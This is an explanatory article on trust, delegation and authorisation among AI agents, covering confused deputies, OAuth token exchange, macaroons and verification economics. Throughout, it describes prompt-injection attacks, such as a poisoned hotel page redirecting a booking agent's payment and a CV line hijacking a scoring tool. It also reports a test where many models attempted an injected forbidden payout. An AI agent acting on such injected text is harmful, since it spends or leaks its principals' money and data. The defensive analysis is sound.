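# Security roles and delegated trust among AI agents, and how they are manipulated

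## Agents, their roles and what it means for one to trust another

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out with ordinary software tools, such as a web search, a database query, an email account or a payment service. Developers increasingly run several agents together, so that one divides up a job, others do the parts, and some relay messages or approve what the rest propose. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) defines such systems by the authority over tools that people delegate to the agents, the persistent memory the agents share and the messages they exchange. Each of these makes one agent depend on another. An attacker who controls one agent, or the text it reads, can use that dependence to reach the rest.

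*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre wrote with government agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks and never granting them broad or unrestricted access. This caution is due partly to how language models handle text and partly to how agents come to rely on one another.

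### What an agent reads

A language model takes in text and predicts what comes next, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its context window is the text it can take into account at any moment. An agent's context window holds the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, descriptions of the available tools, notes from memory, and the tools' output so far.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop that fills the model's context window. The host software shows the model a set of tool definitions, the model emits a structured call, the host executes it, and the result goes back into the window, where it can influence the next choice. A single task may repeat this loop many times. Nobody fixes in advance everything the agent will read, because what it fetches depends on what it has already read.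 Some of that text also lasts. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) includes keeping state across several turns in its definition of an agent.

Nothing in a language model's context window marks, in a way that binds the model, which text has the right to give orders. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C contrasts language models with databases. A database engine executes instructions and stores or compares data. Programmers can keep the two apart with parameterised queries, which fix the structure of the command before adding the user's input, so the engine never interprets the input as a command. A language model has no such separation because it only predicts the next token. Developers can label outside text as data or train a model to rank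 some instructions above others, which can make an attack harder but doesn't build the separation into the underlying mechanism.

Attackers exploit this gap through prompt injection, which means placing text in an agent's input to make the agent follow their instructions. An attacker can type the text directly into the system or put it in something the system will later process. The second form, indirect injection, requires no access to the system. In David C's example, a job candidate hides a line in a CV telling a recruiter's scoring tool to approve the application, and the tool treats the line as an instruction. Programmers can fix SQL injection, the equivalent problem in databases, at its root, but David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever do the same for prompt injection. Although this is a judgement about current language models and not a proof, it is sensible for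 designers to assume that some injections will succeed and to consider what the agent can do when one does.

### Four agents book a trip

Suppose a company gives its staff a travel assistant made up of four agents. An employee asks it for a return flight to Lisbon and three nights in a hotel, for less than €900 in total. The employee is a principal, meaning a person or organisation that an agent acts for. The company, which sets the travel rules and supplies the payment card, is also a principal.

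The request goes to the *planner*, which splits it into finding offers, choosing among them and paying. The planner is the orchestrator, an agent that divides a task and assigns the parts to other agents. It gets its information about the market from the *relay* and never opens an airline's website itself. The relay fetches hotel and airline pages, reads messages from suppliers and condenses them into a short list. It is an intermediary, an agent that routes, summarises, rewrites or relays information passing between others.

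After the planner picks an offer, it delegates the purchase to the *booker*. The booker is a contractor agent, one that carries out a task another agent has delegated to it, and it holds a credential for the company's card so that it can pay. Before the payment goes through, the *approver* checks it against the budget and travel rules, then allows or blocks it. The approver is a gatekeeper, meaning an agent or rule that decides whether a request, message or action may go ahead.

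These roles describe the work being done rather than the kind of software doing it. If the booker delegates seat selection to an airline's agent, the booker becomes an orchestrator for that part of the work. A gatekeeper doesn't have to contain a language model; a line of code that blocks any payment above €900 does the same job, though more crudely. The set of agents can also change during a task, since some agents can create sub-agents.

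The relay uses the hotel's website as a tool, and the text it gets back enters its context window. Surapani and colleagues make the same observation about an email inbox, which an agent needs permission to read and which contains text written by strangers. They suggest keeping two graphs. The delegation graph records who holds authority and who passed it to whom. In the travel system, it runs from the employee and the company through the planner to the booker and the card, and the hotel isn't on it. The provenance graph records where content came from and where it can flow. In this graph, the hotel's text runs from the website through the relay and the planner to the booker, the only agent that can spend money.

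### Believing, obeying and lending authority

"Trust" between agents is a description of behaviour, and people use the word for at least three different behaviours.

An agent can *believe another agent's claim*. The relay reports that a hotel near the station has a room at €110, and the planner builds the trip around that price. If the price is false, the planner makes a bad choice, but the decision is still its own.

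An agent can *obey an instruction* from another agent. When the planner sends the booker a message to buy, that message alone is enough to make the booker buy, so anyone who can write such a message, or get one written, can steer the booker.

A principal or an agent can also *lend authority*, which is the set of actions that a system will let an agent perform. When the company lends the booker its card, the booker can pay without asking each time. The possible harm depends on the card's limits and on what the approver stops, however persuasive the attacker's text is.

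Trusting another agent can mean believing its claims, following its instructions or lending it authority. People separate these easily enough. A traveller may believe a weather site without letting it book anything, and a company may lend a clerk its card without caring what the clerk thinks of hotels. Agents tend to blur them because claims and instructions arrive as text in the same context window. Suppose a relay agent's summary says that a hotel now accepts deposits only at a new account. This is a claim, but if the planning agent copies the account number into its order to the booking agent, the claim works as an instruction and uses authority that the company lent for something else. Peer trust, an agent's readiness to believe or obey another agent without checking, can therefore also let that agent use authority it was never given. Researchers have begun to measure how much peer trust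 current models show.

A hypothetical scenario in the joint guidance from ASD's ACSC and its partners includes all three. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at initial deployment. Over time, other agents come to rely on its outputs. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, which the organisation had classed as low-risk, and uses carefully worded requests to alter contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted identity performed every action.

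### Who is speaking, and what they may cause

Authentication establishes who sent a request, and authorisation settles whether the requested action may happen. An agent can prove its identity and still lack the right to do what it asks. Authentication and authorisation are easy to conflate because ordinary software often does both at login. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US standards body NIST, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) list identification, authorisation and access delegation as separate areas of work. They also ask industry how an agent might prove its authority for one specific action.

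In the travel system, the planner could sign its messages cryptographically. The booker could then verify that a message came from the planner and that nobody altered it on the way. But the signature would still be valid if the employee did not want a €4,000 suite and a stranger's text had manipulated the planner into ordering one.

Either check can fail while the other works. If an attacker steals the planner's signing key, authentication has failed, and every later decision about what "the planner" may do starts from a false premise. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* gives the opposite case. An employee logs in under their own name and asks a company agent for everyone's salaries. The employee has no access to the personnel database; the agent does, for administrative work. If R is the set of permitted pairs of a subject and a resource, then *A Framework for Formalizing LLM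 Agent Security* (2026) puts the condition like this:

(user, database) ∉ R, but (agent, database) ∈ R

If the agent runs the query, the employee gets results that the system would have refused to give them directly. Security engineers call such an agent a confused deputy, meaning a program that someone tricks into using its authority for a party that lacks that authority.

### The compiler and the billing file

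The term "confused deputy" comes from an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Norm Hardy told the story in *The Confused Deputy* in 1988, about eleven years later, and called it "nearly true" because he had changed inessential details.

Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code, in a directory named SYSX. Anyone could run it and name a file to receive optional debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on which language features people used and wrote them to a file called STAT in the same directory. To allow this, its developers gave it a "home files license", which let it write to files in its own directory.

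SYSX also held BILL, the billing information file. A user learned the file's name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system with a request to open the file for writing. The operating system checked the compiler's permissions, found the licence, and opened the file, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

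The user chose the file but had no right to write to it, while the compiler had that right only so that it could record statistics. The operating system received a single request from a program that was allowed to write to the file. In Hardy's phrase, the compiler "serves two masters", and it had no way to specify which master's authority it was using for which file.

The obvious repairs don't work. The compiler could refuse to write any output file in SYSX, but some users might have legitimate access to that directory. It could refuse BILL by name, but SYSX held other sensitive files. Hardy points out that the compiler's code was correct until somebody added the licence. Tymshare then tried a new system call that let the compiler "switch hats" by declaring which of its two authorities it was using. But some applications soon needed more than two, and programs also had authority over things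 other than files.

In *Capability Myths Demolished*, Miller, Yee and Shapiro define the underlying condition, ambient authority, as authority "exercised, but not selected, by its user". They compare it to a world with doors but no keys, where a door opens for anyone who qualifies. The compiler presented a file name, and the system supplied the permission automatically.

Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable reference that both identifies a resource and authorises its holder to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and a user who wanted debugging output would supply another for the output file. A user without a capability for BILL could not make the compiler write to it just by naming it. Miller and colleagues add that capabilities make safe deputies possible but do not guarantee them. A program that tries each of its capabilities until one works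 is again a confused deputy. To avoid this, it must use each capability only for the purpose for which it received it.

### The booker as deputy

Suppose an attacker edits a Lisbon hotel's page so that it directs deposits to the attacker's account. The relay repeats the account number in its summary, the planner puts it in the order, and the booker submits the payment with the company's credential. If the approver checks only the amount, it lets the payment through. The payment service authenticates the booker, confirms that the booker is allowed to pay, and sends the money. The account number corresponds to the file name in Hardy's story, and the card credential to the licence. Surapani and colleagues describe prompt injection in the same way, as untrusted content from a tool borrowing the human user's authority.

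The parallel is inexact because Hardy's culprit and the employee who asks about salaries are both users of the system, whereas the person who edits a hotel page has no account on any of the systems involved. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) gives a definition that fits the hotel case better, in which injected content manipulates an agent into using its legitimate authority for the attacker's goal, a use that was never intended.

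The compiler's remedy is harder to apply to a language model. The compiler was ordinary code, so a programmer could rewrite it to use the right capability for each write. A language model selects its tool and fills in the arguments by processing the whole context window, including the attacker's text. Even if the booker has one key for flights and another for hotels, the text that corrupts the order may also affect which key it uses. David C therefore calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", one whose risk designers can reduce but not remove. He repeats a rule of thumb from a discussion between two developers that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level.

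The travel system only seems to follow that rule. The relay reads the hotel pages and has no card, but its summary goes to the planner, and the planner's order goes to the booker. The booker is therefore still processing the hotel's information, which reaches it through the other two agents, and splitting the work among them only makes this harder to see.

Capabilities can still prevent several kinds of misuse. *DelegateGuard* (2026) combines experiments with proofs for permissions that follow the rule of attenuation, under which each delegation may pass on the same authority or less. It proves that such permissions stop an agent from enlarging its own grant, using one that its principal has revoked, or sending data to outside destinations beyond the grant. It also proves that a monitor that ignores the content and quantity of the data sent cannot prevent a leak through a destination that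 is both authorised and visible to outsiders. For example, if the booking agent may send special requests to a hotel, checking only the destination will not detect a passport number in those requests.

Many developers start with weaker protection than this. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examined the public code of three toolkits for building agents: LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. ("Capability" here means a tool available to an agent, not Hardy's unforgeable reference.) All three let a developer restrict which tools an agent sees. By default, none checks the values in a call against a policy before executing it, so an account number passes if it is well-formed. Mellafe Zuvic fed LangChain a scripted model output that redirected a merchant's payouts to an attacker, and the default path applied the change to a mock account. Developers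 can add the missing check themselves, and the paper does not claim that the defaults are a vulnerability in the formal sense. Mellafe Zuvic is an independent researcher and proposes his own control to fill the gap.

Mellafe Zuvic also reports a companion test of how often 27 real models would produce such a call. The injected text presented the forbidden action as a necessary step in the user's task. The twelve models he groups as cheap enough for high-volume work attempted the action in 60% of trials on average, and the fifteen flagship models in 19%. Two of the cheaper models attempted it every time, and one flagship never did. These were attempts in a sandbox, and the attack success rate, the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal, would also depend on whatever stands between the model's call and the payment.

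### What the attacker controls

Everything that follows assumes an attacker who controls one input, one message channel or one agent, but not the whole system.

An attacker who controls an input can write text that some agent will read, such as the hotel page, a guest review or an email to the relay. Mellafe Zuvic describes this attacker as controlling "content, not code", since they cannot change the software, the tools or the policy. An attacker who controls a channel can read, alter or add messages on one link, such as the one between the relay and the planner. An attacker who controls an agent decides everything it sends and can use every permission it holds. *Delegation Without Trust* includes the compromised sub-agent among its adversaries and warns that over-broad authority extends the damage beyond the sub-agent's task. It also includes the thief who copies an agent's credential and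 replays it from elsewhere.

Detecting injected text is very different from detecting a backdoor trained into the model's weights, but both result in a message or tool call that the agent should not have produced. The other agents see only that output, so how the agent was compromised matters less than one might expect.

The assumption excludes an attacker who administers the company's servers or can rewrite the payment policy, since such a person has no need to deceive an agent. It covers an attacker who has taken over only the relay. The relay has no card and approves nothing, so to get money the attacker has to make the planner believe the relay, the booker act on the result, and the approver approve the payment.

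## How a task and its permissions pass to a contractor agent

What an attacker gains by taking over a contractor agent depends on what the agent received with the job. This includes text, such as the task description, and a credential, which is data that a service accepts as evidence that the holder may act. Ordinary software can check a credential against fixed rules, but only a model or a person can judge whether the text is true or sensible.

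### A drinks order, step by step

Suppose a company gives its events agent $500 for refreshments at a workshop. The events agent delegates the lunch to a catering agent with a limit of $200, and the catering agent delegates the drinks to an ordering agent with a limit of $50. The sequence from the company to the ordering agent is a delegation chain. The ordering agent buys supplies for every department, so it also has a standing account with a wholesaler that allows purchases of up to $10,000.

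The last delegation starts with a task description: thirty bottles of water and ten of juice, delivered by eleven on Thursday. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind proposal for how agents should hand work to one another, recommends that the description also specify resource limits, how often the contractor reports, and the certifications it must hold. Under what the paper calls contract-first decomposition, a delegator should hand over a task only if it can verify the outcome precisely, and otherwise keep splitting the task until it can. Anyone at the door can check the drinks order by counting forty bottles, which would not be possible with a request for "nice drinks".

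The catering agent then gives the ordering agent a credential for the payment. The ordering agent reads the wholesaler's catalogue, picks products and places the order. It may also delegate again, such as by asking a courier's agent to arrange delivery. When it has finished, it usually sends a message that the job is complete, perhaps with a receipt. The catering agent then accepts or rejects the result. In the scheme of Tomašev and colleagues, acceptance releases the payment, updates the contractor's reputation and settles who is liable, so a careless acceptance is hard to undo.

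An attacker can interfere at any of these points by altering the description in transit, copying the credential, planting text in the catalogue or falsifying the report. The report may also contain hidden instructions for whoever reads it, a technique that belongs with attacks on intermediaries.

### Three ways to lend authority

The company could share a principal's credential, for example by giving the ordering agent the events manager's password for the wholesaler's website. The wholesaler then cannot tell the agent from the manager, and the agent can do whatever the manager can. South (2025) writes in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation, that agents often act this way today, so logs record their actions as the user's. To end the agent's access, the company has to change the password for everyone who uses it.

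*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) describes a cruder version of sharing, in which a user pastes credit card details into an agent's context window and tells it to keep to a budget. The budget holds only while the model follows that instruction and no injected text overrides it.

Alternatively, the ordering agent can pay from its own standing account. The wholesaler's log then shows which agent placed the order, but not for whom. The account has to cover the largest order any department might need, so the drinks job runs under a $10,000 limit, and the $50 limit appears only in the task description. This arrangement gives rise to confused deputies.

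The remaining option is a token made for the job. A token is a short piece of data, protected against alteration, that a service checks before it acts. This one would name the manager as the person granting authority and the ordering agent as the party using it, and would let the agent spend up to $50 at one wholesaler until Thursday.

South and colleagues describe how a user could delegate authority to an agent with OpenID Connect, a login standard. The user logs in with an identity provider and registers the agent there. Three tokens are then used together. An ID token identifies the user, and an agent-ID token identifies the agent and can list its capabilities and known limitations. The user signs the third, a delegation token, which refers to the other two and states the limits of the grant and its expiry date. A service that trusts the identity provider can check that the three tokens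 belong together before letting the agent act.

The design has drawbacks that its designers acknowledge. Users may have to sign in separately for each service an agent needs, much as they do when setting up a new email program. The identity provider also sees all of these logins, so it can build a profile of what a person's agents do.

### Trading a token for a narrower one

OAuth is a standard that lets a user give one application limited access to an account held elsewhere without sharing a password. An authorisation server issues the application a token, which the service holding the account checks. *RFC 8693* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) defines an extension called token exchange, in which a program presents one token and receives another suited to its next step.

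In the example, the catering agent proves its identity to the authorisation server, then sends a *subject token*, which identifies the person it is working for. It can add an *actor token*, which identifies the agent that will use the new authority. The request can also name the target service and the permissions wanted, called the scope. The server validates the tokens, applies its policy and returns a new token. This token is often short-lived, and in the specification's own example it lasts one minute.

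Jones and colleagues distinguish impersonation from delegation. With impersonation, the new token identifies only the user, so the service treats the agent as that user, although the token may still limit what the agent can do and for how long. With delegation, the token's "sub" field names the user and its "act" field names the agent currently acting. If the work passes through several agents, each earlier actor is nested inside the later one, so the token records the chain.

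The specification includes the earlier actors in that history for information only, and forbids a service to use them when deciding whether to grant access. Under this rule, a wholesaler that learned the catering agent was compromised could not refuse the ordering agent's token on that ground. South's OpenID Foundation paper goes further than the specification and says that the service at the end of a chain should be able to verify the whole path back to the user cryptographically. With a nested list, the service has to trust the authorisation server's account of the path, because the list contains no separate proof from each agent.

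Token exchange doesn't guarantee attenuation either. Jones and colleagues mention that the new token might be narrower and suggest using the scope to limit abuse, but they leave the decision to the server. A program that carelessly requests "read" and "pay" at both a calendar and a wholesaler is requesting all four combinations, including payments through the calendar service if it supports them. The exchange also happens only once and leaves no tight link between the old token and the new one. If the company cancels the catering agent's token, the ordering agent's may stay valid until it expires, unless the developers have built a way to pass the cancellation on.

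### Restrictions that nobody downstream can remove

Unlike token exchange, macaroons don't need a server to be available at each step. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) starts from the cookies that websites use to recognise a logged-in browser. These cookies are easy to steal and carry broad authority. A macaroon is a similar token, but any holder can add caveats, which are conditions that must be true for the token to work.

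The construction uses an HMAC, a function that combines a secret key with a message to produce a short tag. Without the key, nobody can feasibly produce the right tag, and the tag doesn't reveal the key. Let k be a secret that only the wholesaler has, id the token's identifier, and c₁, c₂ and so on the caveats. The tags are then:

t₀ = HMAC(k, id)

tᵢ = HMAC(tᵢ₋₁, cᵢ)

Each tag is the key for the next. Suppose the events agent holds t₀ for a $500 allowance. It adds the caveat "at most $200", computes t₁ and gives the catering agent the identifier, the caveat and t₁, but not t₀. The catering agent adds "at most $50" and passes t₂ to the ordering agent in the same way. When the ordering agent presents its token, the wholesaler recomputes the chain from k, compares the result with the token's last tag and checks that every caveat holds.

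The ordering agent can add further caveats, using t₂ as the key. It cannot remove the $50 caveat, because that requires t₁, and recovering t₁ from t₂ would mean breaking the HMAC. The catering agent still has t₁, so an attacker who takes over that agent gets the $200 token.

Madden (2024), in a talk on using macaroons with OAuth, shows that ordinary OAuth fields can serve as caveats. If several caveats set an expiry time, the earliest applies. He also gives reasons not to use macaroons, including the lack of a formal standard and developers' dislike of the software library used in place of one. A wholesaler must also keep the key k secret, so no outside party can check a macaroon. Biscuits, a related format, avoid this by using public-key signatures.

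Tomašev and colleagues propose building "delegation capability tokens" for AI agents on macaroons or Biscuits. In their example, a delegator wraps its access to a Google Drive server in a token that only allows reading one project folder. Each later agent could restrict the token further without asking anybody.

### Intersections and unions

Let U be the set of actions the principal may authorise, and let sᵢ be the set of actions that the i-th delegation permits. Under attenuation, the agent at the end of a chain of n delegations holds

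Aₙ = U ∩ s₁ ∩ s₂ ∩ … ∩ sₙ

An action is in the intersection only if every set being intersected contains it, so another delegation can remove actions but cannot add any. For spending limits, the intersection is the smallest limit. With U at $500, s₁ at $200 and s₂ at $50, the ordering agent can spend $50. If an attacker took control of the catering agent and raised s₂ to $5,000, the ordering agent's limit would be $200, no more than the catering agent could already spend.

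Shared passwords and standing accounts produce a different sum. Write Sᵢ for everything that agent i can do with the credentials it holds, whichever job it is working on. An attacker who can get agents 1 to m to do as asked can reach

R = S₁ ∪ S₂ ∪ … ∪ Sₘ

Because R is a union, it includes every permission held by any of the agents. It is an upper limit, which the attacker approaches as more of the agents comply. In the example, the ordering agent alone adds the authority to spend $10,000, 200 times what the drinks job required. R also allows combinations of permissions that no single agent had. If the catering agent can read the staff's dietary and medical notes and the ordering agent can message suppliers, an attacker who can steer both can send the medical notes to a supplier.

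Giving an ordering agent a narrow token doesn't help much if its standing account remains open. The agent would then have the permissions of both, and an attacker who manipulated it could use the account's broader access. To prevent this, the wholesaler has to refuse the standing account for delegated jobs, or the company has to close it. I suspect many businesses will find this hard, because they set up standing accounts so that nobody has to arrange permission for every order.

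Attenuation also limits each token separately, not the total. The events agent could give $200 tokens to four different contractors. Each token is within the agent's own $500 limit, but together they allow $800. Similarly, an agent could use a $50 token ten times unless something counts the uses. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes a system that issues single-use credentials. Before issuing one, the system reserves the amount against both a per-transaction limit and a total limit in a single step, so that two simultaneous requests cannot reserve the same money. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a related design, Bounded Agents, which tracks a session's history and budget and rejects prohibited combinations of actions. Both designs need an up-to-date shared record, so they give up the main convenience of macaroons, the ability to delegate without contacting anyone.

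Someone also has to choose each sᵢ, and *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* points out that this choice may depend on a model, even where cryptography prevents later agents from enlarging sᵢ. An orchestrator that has read an attacker's text may delegate its full $500 budget for a $50 job, and every check will pass. Tomašev and colleagues would restrict which permissions an agent may grant to others, separately from those it may use itself, and would have an outside verifier approve the transfer when the agent cannot judge its contractors.

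### What a token leaves out

The ordering agent's token lets it spend up to $50 at one wholesaler. If the wholesaler sells gift cards, the agent could spend the $50 on a gift card instead of juice. The company could exclude gift cards, but it would have to anticipate every other misuse too, and the wholesaler still wouldn't check whether an order serves the job's purpose of providing drinks for people at a workshop.

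South and colleagues separate *resource scoping*, which lists the data and tools an agent may use, from *task scoping*, which describes what it may do with them. Ordinary software can reliably enforce limits on resources because they are easy to list, but tasks are often too open-ended for that. They therefore make resource limits the foundation and use plain-language instructions as additional guidance. In their example, a user writes that an agent may read and write the folders about one project but not the financial ones. A language model turns the sentence into a formal policy listing the folders, and the user corrects and approves it.

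The paper extends the method to two agents. Alice, a project management agent, asks Bob, an accounting agent, for some figures and passes on a description of what the user authorised. Bob replies with a structured version of the permissions as he understands them: read-only access to one dataset, and only the columns for total amount and vendor name. The user or Alice approves this version, and a log records it. This makes any misunderstanding visible before Bob accesses the data. But if Alice approves it, one language model is checking another's interpretation, and injected text could have influenced either of them. Users miss errors too, particularly in long policies. And if Bob belongs to another company, Alice's user depends on that company to enforce the limits, a weakness the paper acknowledges.

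Payment protocols are designed to preserve more of the user's intention. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), as South describes it, the user signs an *intent mandate* that records the instruction and later a *cart mandate* that approves a particular purchase. For a task the user has authorised in advance, the agent may create the cart mandate itself if the purchase meets the conditions in the intent mandate. The two mandates are good evidence in a dispute because they prove what the user asked for and what the agent bought. But a program can check the purchase only against conditions that somebody stated exactly, such as price or seller.

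The contractor may not know what its work is for. Tomašev and colleagues warn that a malicious delegator can divide a harmful project into pieces that each look innocent, so that the harm appears only when someone puts the results together. They borrow the term "zone of indifference" from research on organisations to describe the range of orders that a subordinate carries out without thinking about them. In a long chain of agents with a wide zone, a small misunderstanding at the top can pass all the way down unquestioned. They propose that agents query requests that are permitted but ambiguous, but caution that too many queries would teach human overseers to approve everything.

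A signature on the contractor's report proves who sent it, but neither the signature nor the tokens prove that the report is true. Even an honest report can mislead. South and colleagues imagine a text-only agent that makes diagnoses for a physician and cannot process a specialist's video assessment. The agent adds a standard caveat that it did not use all the available information, and the physician overlooks it. South and colleagues suggest listing such limitations in the agent's credential so that the patient portal can request a human review. This covers only limitations the developer knows about beforehand, and a credential issued before the work began cannot show what happened during it.

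### When to check a report

Checking every report costs money, and sometimes as much as doing the job again. A delegator that wants to minimise its expected losses should check when

catch rate × error rate × loss > cost of the check

Suppose a check finds 90% of errors, 2% of reports contain an error, and a missed error costs $5,000. A check then saves an average of 0.9 × 0.02 × $5,000 = $90, so it is worth making if it costs $20. At the same rates and with the same $20 check, checking is worthwhile only for tasks where a missed error would cost more than about $1,111.

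The rule works for accidents, because accidents don't depend on whether anyone is going to check. But an attacker who knows or guesses the threshold can choose to corrupt only tasks worth $1,100. Using the 2% average error rate for all tasks, a check on one of these appears to be worth $19.80, so the delegator skips it. The error rate on the tasks the attacker picked is actually 100%, and a check would have saved $990 on average. After ten such tasks, the delegator has saved $200 on checks and lost $11,000.

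The catch rate also depends on whether an error is honest or deliberate. A check may find 90% of honest mistakes, such as a wrong quantity, by comparing the report with the receipt, but an attacker who forges a matching receipt will pass it. If the check catches 10% of forgeries, 90% will get through even when the delegator checks every report.

To limit the burden of verification, Tomašev and colleagues propose a "complexity floor", below which short, certain and unimportant tasks skip the full procedure. This is reasonable, but an attacker who can see the floor will use tasks that fall below it. They also propose safety floors, which are mandatory checks for certain kinds of task, such as financial transactions. These are more useful against an attacker because they don't depend on an estimate of how often things go wrong.

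A delegator can also check at random. Let q be the share of reports it checks and c the catch rate, and suppose the attacker gains G if the fraud succeeds and loses F if the check exposes it. Fraud pays as long as

(1 − qc) × G > qc × F

Even if the delegator checks everything and catches 90% of fraud, the penalty F must exceed one ninth of the gain G to make fraud unprofitable. For a $1,100 fraud, that is about $122. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that contractors deposit a bond which they forfeit for bad work, and their sample bid offers a $0.50 bond on a $5 job. These figures are only illustrative, but they show that a bond sized to the price of the work can fall far short of the damage the contractor could do. Forfeiting the bond also punishes the contractor's owner, not an outsider who has hijacked the contractor with injected text, although the prospect of losing it may persuade the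 owner to protect the agent better.

Getting better evidence often helps more than checking more often. The catering agent could ask the wholesaler for the order record instead of relying on the ordering agent's account, so an attacker would have to corrupt two parties. Tomašev and colleagues list direct inspection, audits by a trusted third party, votes among several agents and cryptographic proofs as ways to check work. Cryptographic proofs are the strongest of these within a narrow field. They can show that a particular program ran correctly on a particular input without revealing the input, but not that the input was true or that anyone delivered the juice.

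### Who answers for the result

In a chain where A delegates to B and B to C, A usually has no agreement with C and may not be able to observe it. B may also withhold C's identity from A. Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose that B check C's work, sign a summary and pass it to A with its own results. A then checks B's work and verifies that B checked C's. If C causes a loss, A holds B responsible and B tries to recover the loss from C. This spares A from auditing C directly, but A's knowledge of C then depends entirely on B, so a compromised B can falsely vouch for C's work. Tomašev and colleagues also propose that an independent body certify B's checking procedures, which helps only if B still follows them after it is compromised.

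Responsibility becomes more diffuse as the delegation chain lengthens, and nobody can expect a user to inspect the fifth subcontractor. Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose "liability firebreaks", fixed points where an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens downstream or stop and ask the human principal for fresh authority. They want stricter firebreaks for irreversible actions, such as a trade or an email to an outsider.

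An agent has no money of its own, so a person or company must ultimately bear each of these duties. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) therefore uses two records. *Ownership* ties an agent to the human responsible for it. *Delegation* gives the agent a particular permission for a fixed period, which the owner can cut short if the agent misbehaves. After a permission expires, it is thus still clear who must answer for what the agent did while the permission was valid.

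Courts may assign responsibility regardless of what the tokens contain. South and colleagues discuss the doctrine of apparent authority, under which an agent's acts can bind a principal if a reasonable outsider would have thought the agent was authorised. They also describe a case in which Air Canada denied liability for information its website chatbot gave a customer. The judge treated the chatbot as part of the airline's digital infrastructure and held the company responsible. How the law of agency will apply to more autonomous systems is unsettled. A verifiable delegation would at least let outsiders check an agent's authority instead of inferring it from appearances.

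### Delegation between organisations

These mechanisms work best inside one company. According to South's OpenID Foundation paper, existing OAuth methods work well when an agent uses several tools under a single identity provider and the user is present. The company's administrators can then decide what each permission means, see every log and switch an agent off. Difficulties start when the agent ordering the work belongs to another company.

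One difficulty in delegating a task to another firm's agent is establishing who the agent is. SPIFFE, a standard for issuing short-lived cryptographic identities to programs, relies on control over the machines that run them, and two firms don't control each other's machines. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) compares central registries with decentralised identifiers, which make agents less dependent on any one provider but are more complex to build and coordinate. Permissions don't translate easily between firms either, because each service defines for itself what a scope such as "orders" includes.

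Withdrawing authority is harder still, and South calls the problem largely unsolved. If the company cancels the catering agent's access, no mechanism immediately extends the cancellation to macaroons that other firms' agents have already narrowed and passed on. The OpenID Foundation is developing a way for organisations to send one another security signals for this purpose. In the meantime, South recommends capping how many times an agent may use a credential, which limits the harm from a late cancellation. Cancelling access too readily also causes problems, because several principals may share an agent. VERA, a design that *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* reviews, cancels individual links in the delegation graph and keeps a shared agent accessible as long as one independent, valid path to it remains.

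Asking the user to approve actions doesn't scale well. South recommends CIBA, an OpenID method that sends an approval request to the user's phone while the agent carries on, but only for unusual or risky actions. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of the available standards, judges that CIBA cannot keep up with the rate at which autonomous agents act. Both can be right if risky actions are rare and the system recognises them, but recognising them is hard when an attacker is trying to make them look routine.

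The protocols that agents use most cover only parts of the problem. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), Anthropic's protocol for connecting models to tools, launched without authentication and later adopted OAuth. According to South, OAuth secures the link between the agent's software and the tool server, but the server often relies on custom code to log in to the service behind it. Tomašev and colleagues add that MCP has no built-in way to give a caller only limited use of a tool. *AI Identity* notes that Google's A2A, a protocol for messages between agents, leaves authorisation to other standards. Tomašev and colleagues object that a delegator using A2A would accept a task marked "completed" without further verification. AP2 can cap what an agent spends but cannot check the quality of the work or hold back payment until the work is done.

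Meanwhile, companies are adopting incompatible products. Microsoft and Okta, among others, sell identity systems for agents, and South warns that these proprietary designs could leave each agent needing many separate identities. Payments also have several protocols. Besides AP2, *Provable Authority* lists one from OpenAI and Stripe for checkout and one from Visa for proving an agent's identity to merchants.

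There is no agreed format for recording who is acting for whom. OAuth token exchange has an "act" field, but *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) notes that no consistent profile governs its use across the different kinds of OAuth token. The draft, which McGuinness submitted as an individual in April, would give the registered software, the authorising principal and the acting agent separate fields. It is not a standard, and for now firms that want their agents to delegate to one another have to rely on proprietary conventions.

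## How an agent decides which other agents to obey

A well-made access token limits what a contractor agent can do, but within that limit the model still has to respond to whatever is in its context window. Whether it carries out another agent's request depends partly on where in that window the developer's software puts the request and partly on the sender named in the text.

### Four slots and no place for a colleague

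Chat models take a conversation as a list of labelled messages. *System* messages hold the developer's standing instructions, *user* messages hold requests, *assistant* messages hold the model's earlier replies, and *tool* messages hold tool results. Software then joins the messages into one sequence of tokens, with special markers between them. The model receives the labels as tokens too, and nothing outside the model enforces them.

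Developers train models to act on the labels by showing them conversations in which instructions conflict and rewarding answers that follow the higher-ranked one, usually system over user and user over tool output. If a travel company's system message restricts an assistant to travel and a user asks for tax advice, the model should decline. If a web page in the tool slot contains an order to forward the user's emails, the model should treat the order as part of the page's content. But when nothing ranked higher forbids a request in the user slot, the model should carry it out. The model only learns a tendency to behave this way, so it can fail to do so.

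This order of precedence assumes one developer, one user and some tools. Another agent is none of these, so the software has to give that agent's messages a role normally used for one of them.

| Slot | What it normally holds | How another agent's text gets there |
|---|---|---|
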